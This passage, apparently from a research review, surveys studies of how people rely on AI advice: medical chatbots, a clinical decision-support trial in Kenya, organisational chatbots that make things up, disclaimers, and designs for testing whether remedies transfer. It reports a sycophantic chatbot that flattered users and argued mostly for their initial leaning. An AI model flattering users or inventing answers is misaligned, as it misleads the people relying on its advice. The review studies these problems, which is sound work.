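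Bean and colleagues also looked for tests that could replace human participants. The models' scores on medical exam questions were poor predictors of how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among these users. Language models playing patients did better than real people and named the right conditions in different cases.

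The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, although all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. The researchers tested the models without users, so we don't know whether people would do better with them than with the 2024 models. Bean and colleagues' participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or check the advice more carefully.

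*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of professionals treating real patients. At 16 clinics in Kenya, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI help and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance. The trial found no sign of harm. Patient outcomes can show whether giving clinicians AI help improves care overall, but not how often a clinician followed a wrong suggestion.

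### Advice from an organisation's chatbot

People also get advice from chatbots that belong to an airline, a hospital or an employer, and may assume that the organisation has checked the answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies to find out whether people notice when such a system makes something up. They found few direct studies of these chatbots in real settings, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks like the ones above.

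Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a follow rate combines: whether a person doubts an answer, whether they check it, and whether they use it. Someone may doubt an airline's answer about refunds and still use it because checking takes too long. Nearly all the studies measured use, and few measured doubt or checking directly. If a remedy such as a warning fails in a new setting, a follow rate alone can't show whether people ignored it or took it seriously but had no way to check the answer.

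Their review is less favourable to disclaimers than Bo and colleagues' LSAT result. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they considered. In one trial, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with a warning that it can make mistakes as without one. Bo and colleagues also doubt that their disclaimer would keep working. Their participants typically finished the experiment in under ten minutes, but people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

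Describing where an AI tends to fail seems more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three domains. But none of the studies in the review compared topics within one experiment, so we can't say, for example, whether customers are more suspicious of a bank's chatbot when it quotes an interest rate than when it gives the opening hours.

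### Designs that would test transfer

The simplest direct test would give people the same AI and the same remedy on two reasoning tests, with many questions from each, and estimate how much the remedy's effect differs between them. This takes more people than most experimenters recruit. If the estimates of the effect on each test are independent and equally precise, the uncertainty of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either one. Estimating the difference as precisely as a single effect is usually estimated therefore requires twice as many people on each test.

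A more ambitious design treats the tasks as a sample. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used 30 tasks, including investment choices, forecasts and decisions about sharing money. They took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick the ones most likely to give a striking result. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten randomly chosen tasks. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then made a decision.

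The chatbot was sycophantic, tending to agree with people and flatter them. It gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The researchers found at least weak evidence (p < .10) that people moved closer together in ten of the 30 tasks and further apart in one. If there were no real effects, about three tasks would pass that threshold by chance.

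An experiment that used only one of these tasks would most likely have found no clear result, and with bad luck could have found the opposite of the average result. Expert judgement would not have helped, since 82.3% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

The same approach would suit reliance on wrong answers. An experimenter could draw questions at random from LSAT papers, reflection tests, mazes and medical cases, and randomly vary the AI's accuracy, how easy its answers are to check, and whether people get feedback. She could then use the results from all but one type of test to predict the follow rates on the last type. If the predictions were good, researchers would have a reason to trust similar predictions for a test that nobody had tried.

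Other designs separate stages that most experiments combine. In the forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), advice appears automatically in one part, and in another people must enter a code within a time limit to get it. This distinguishes people who would use advice if they had it from people who would go and get it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people read three AI advisors' replies to eight dilemmas, said which advisor they would ask, and later chose among the same advisors for new tasks. This can show whether people's preferences, formed from advice they have seen, still hold when they need advice on something else.

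Organisations could run the most realistic tests themselves. An airline with a chatbot could randomly show some customers a general warning, others a link to the relevant rule, and others nothing. It could then record who opened the link, who found the mistake when the chatbot was wrong, and who acted on the answer. The airline would not need to plant errors, but staff would need to check a random sample of the chatbot's answers, since otherwise it would learn only about the mistakes that customers noticed.
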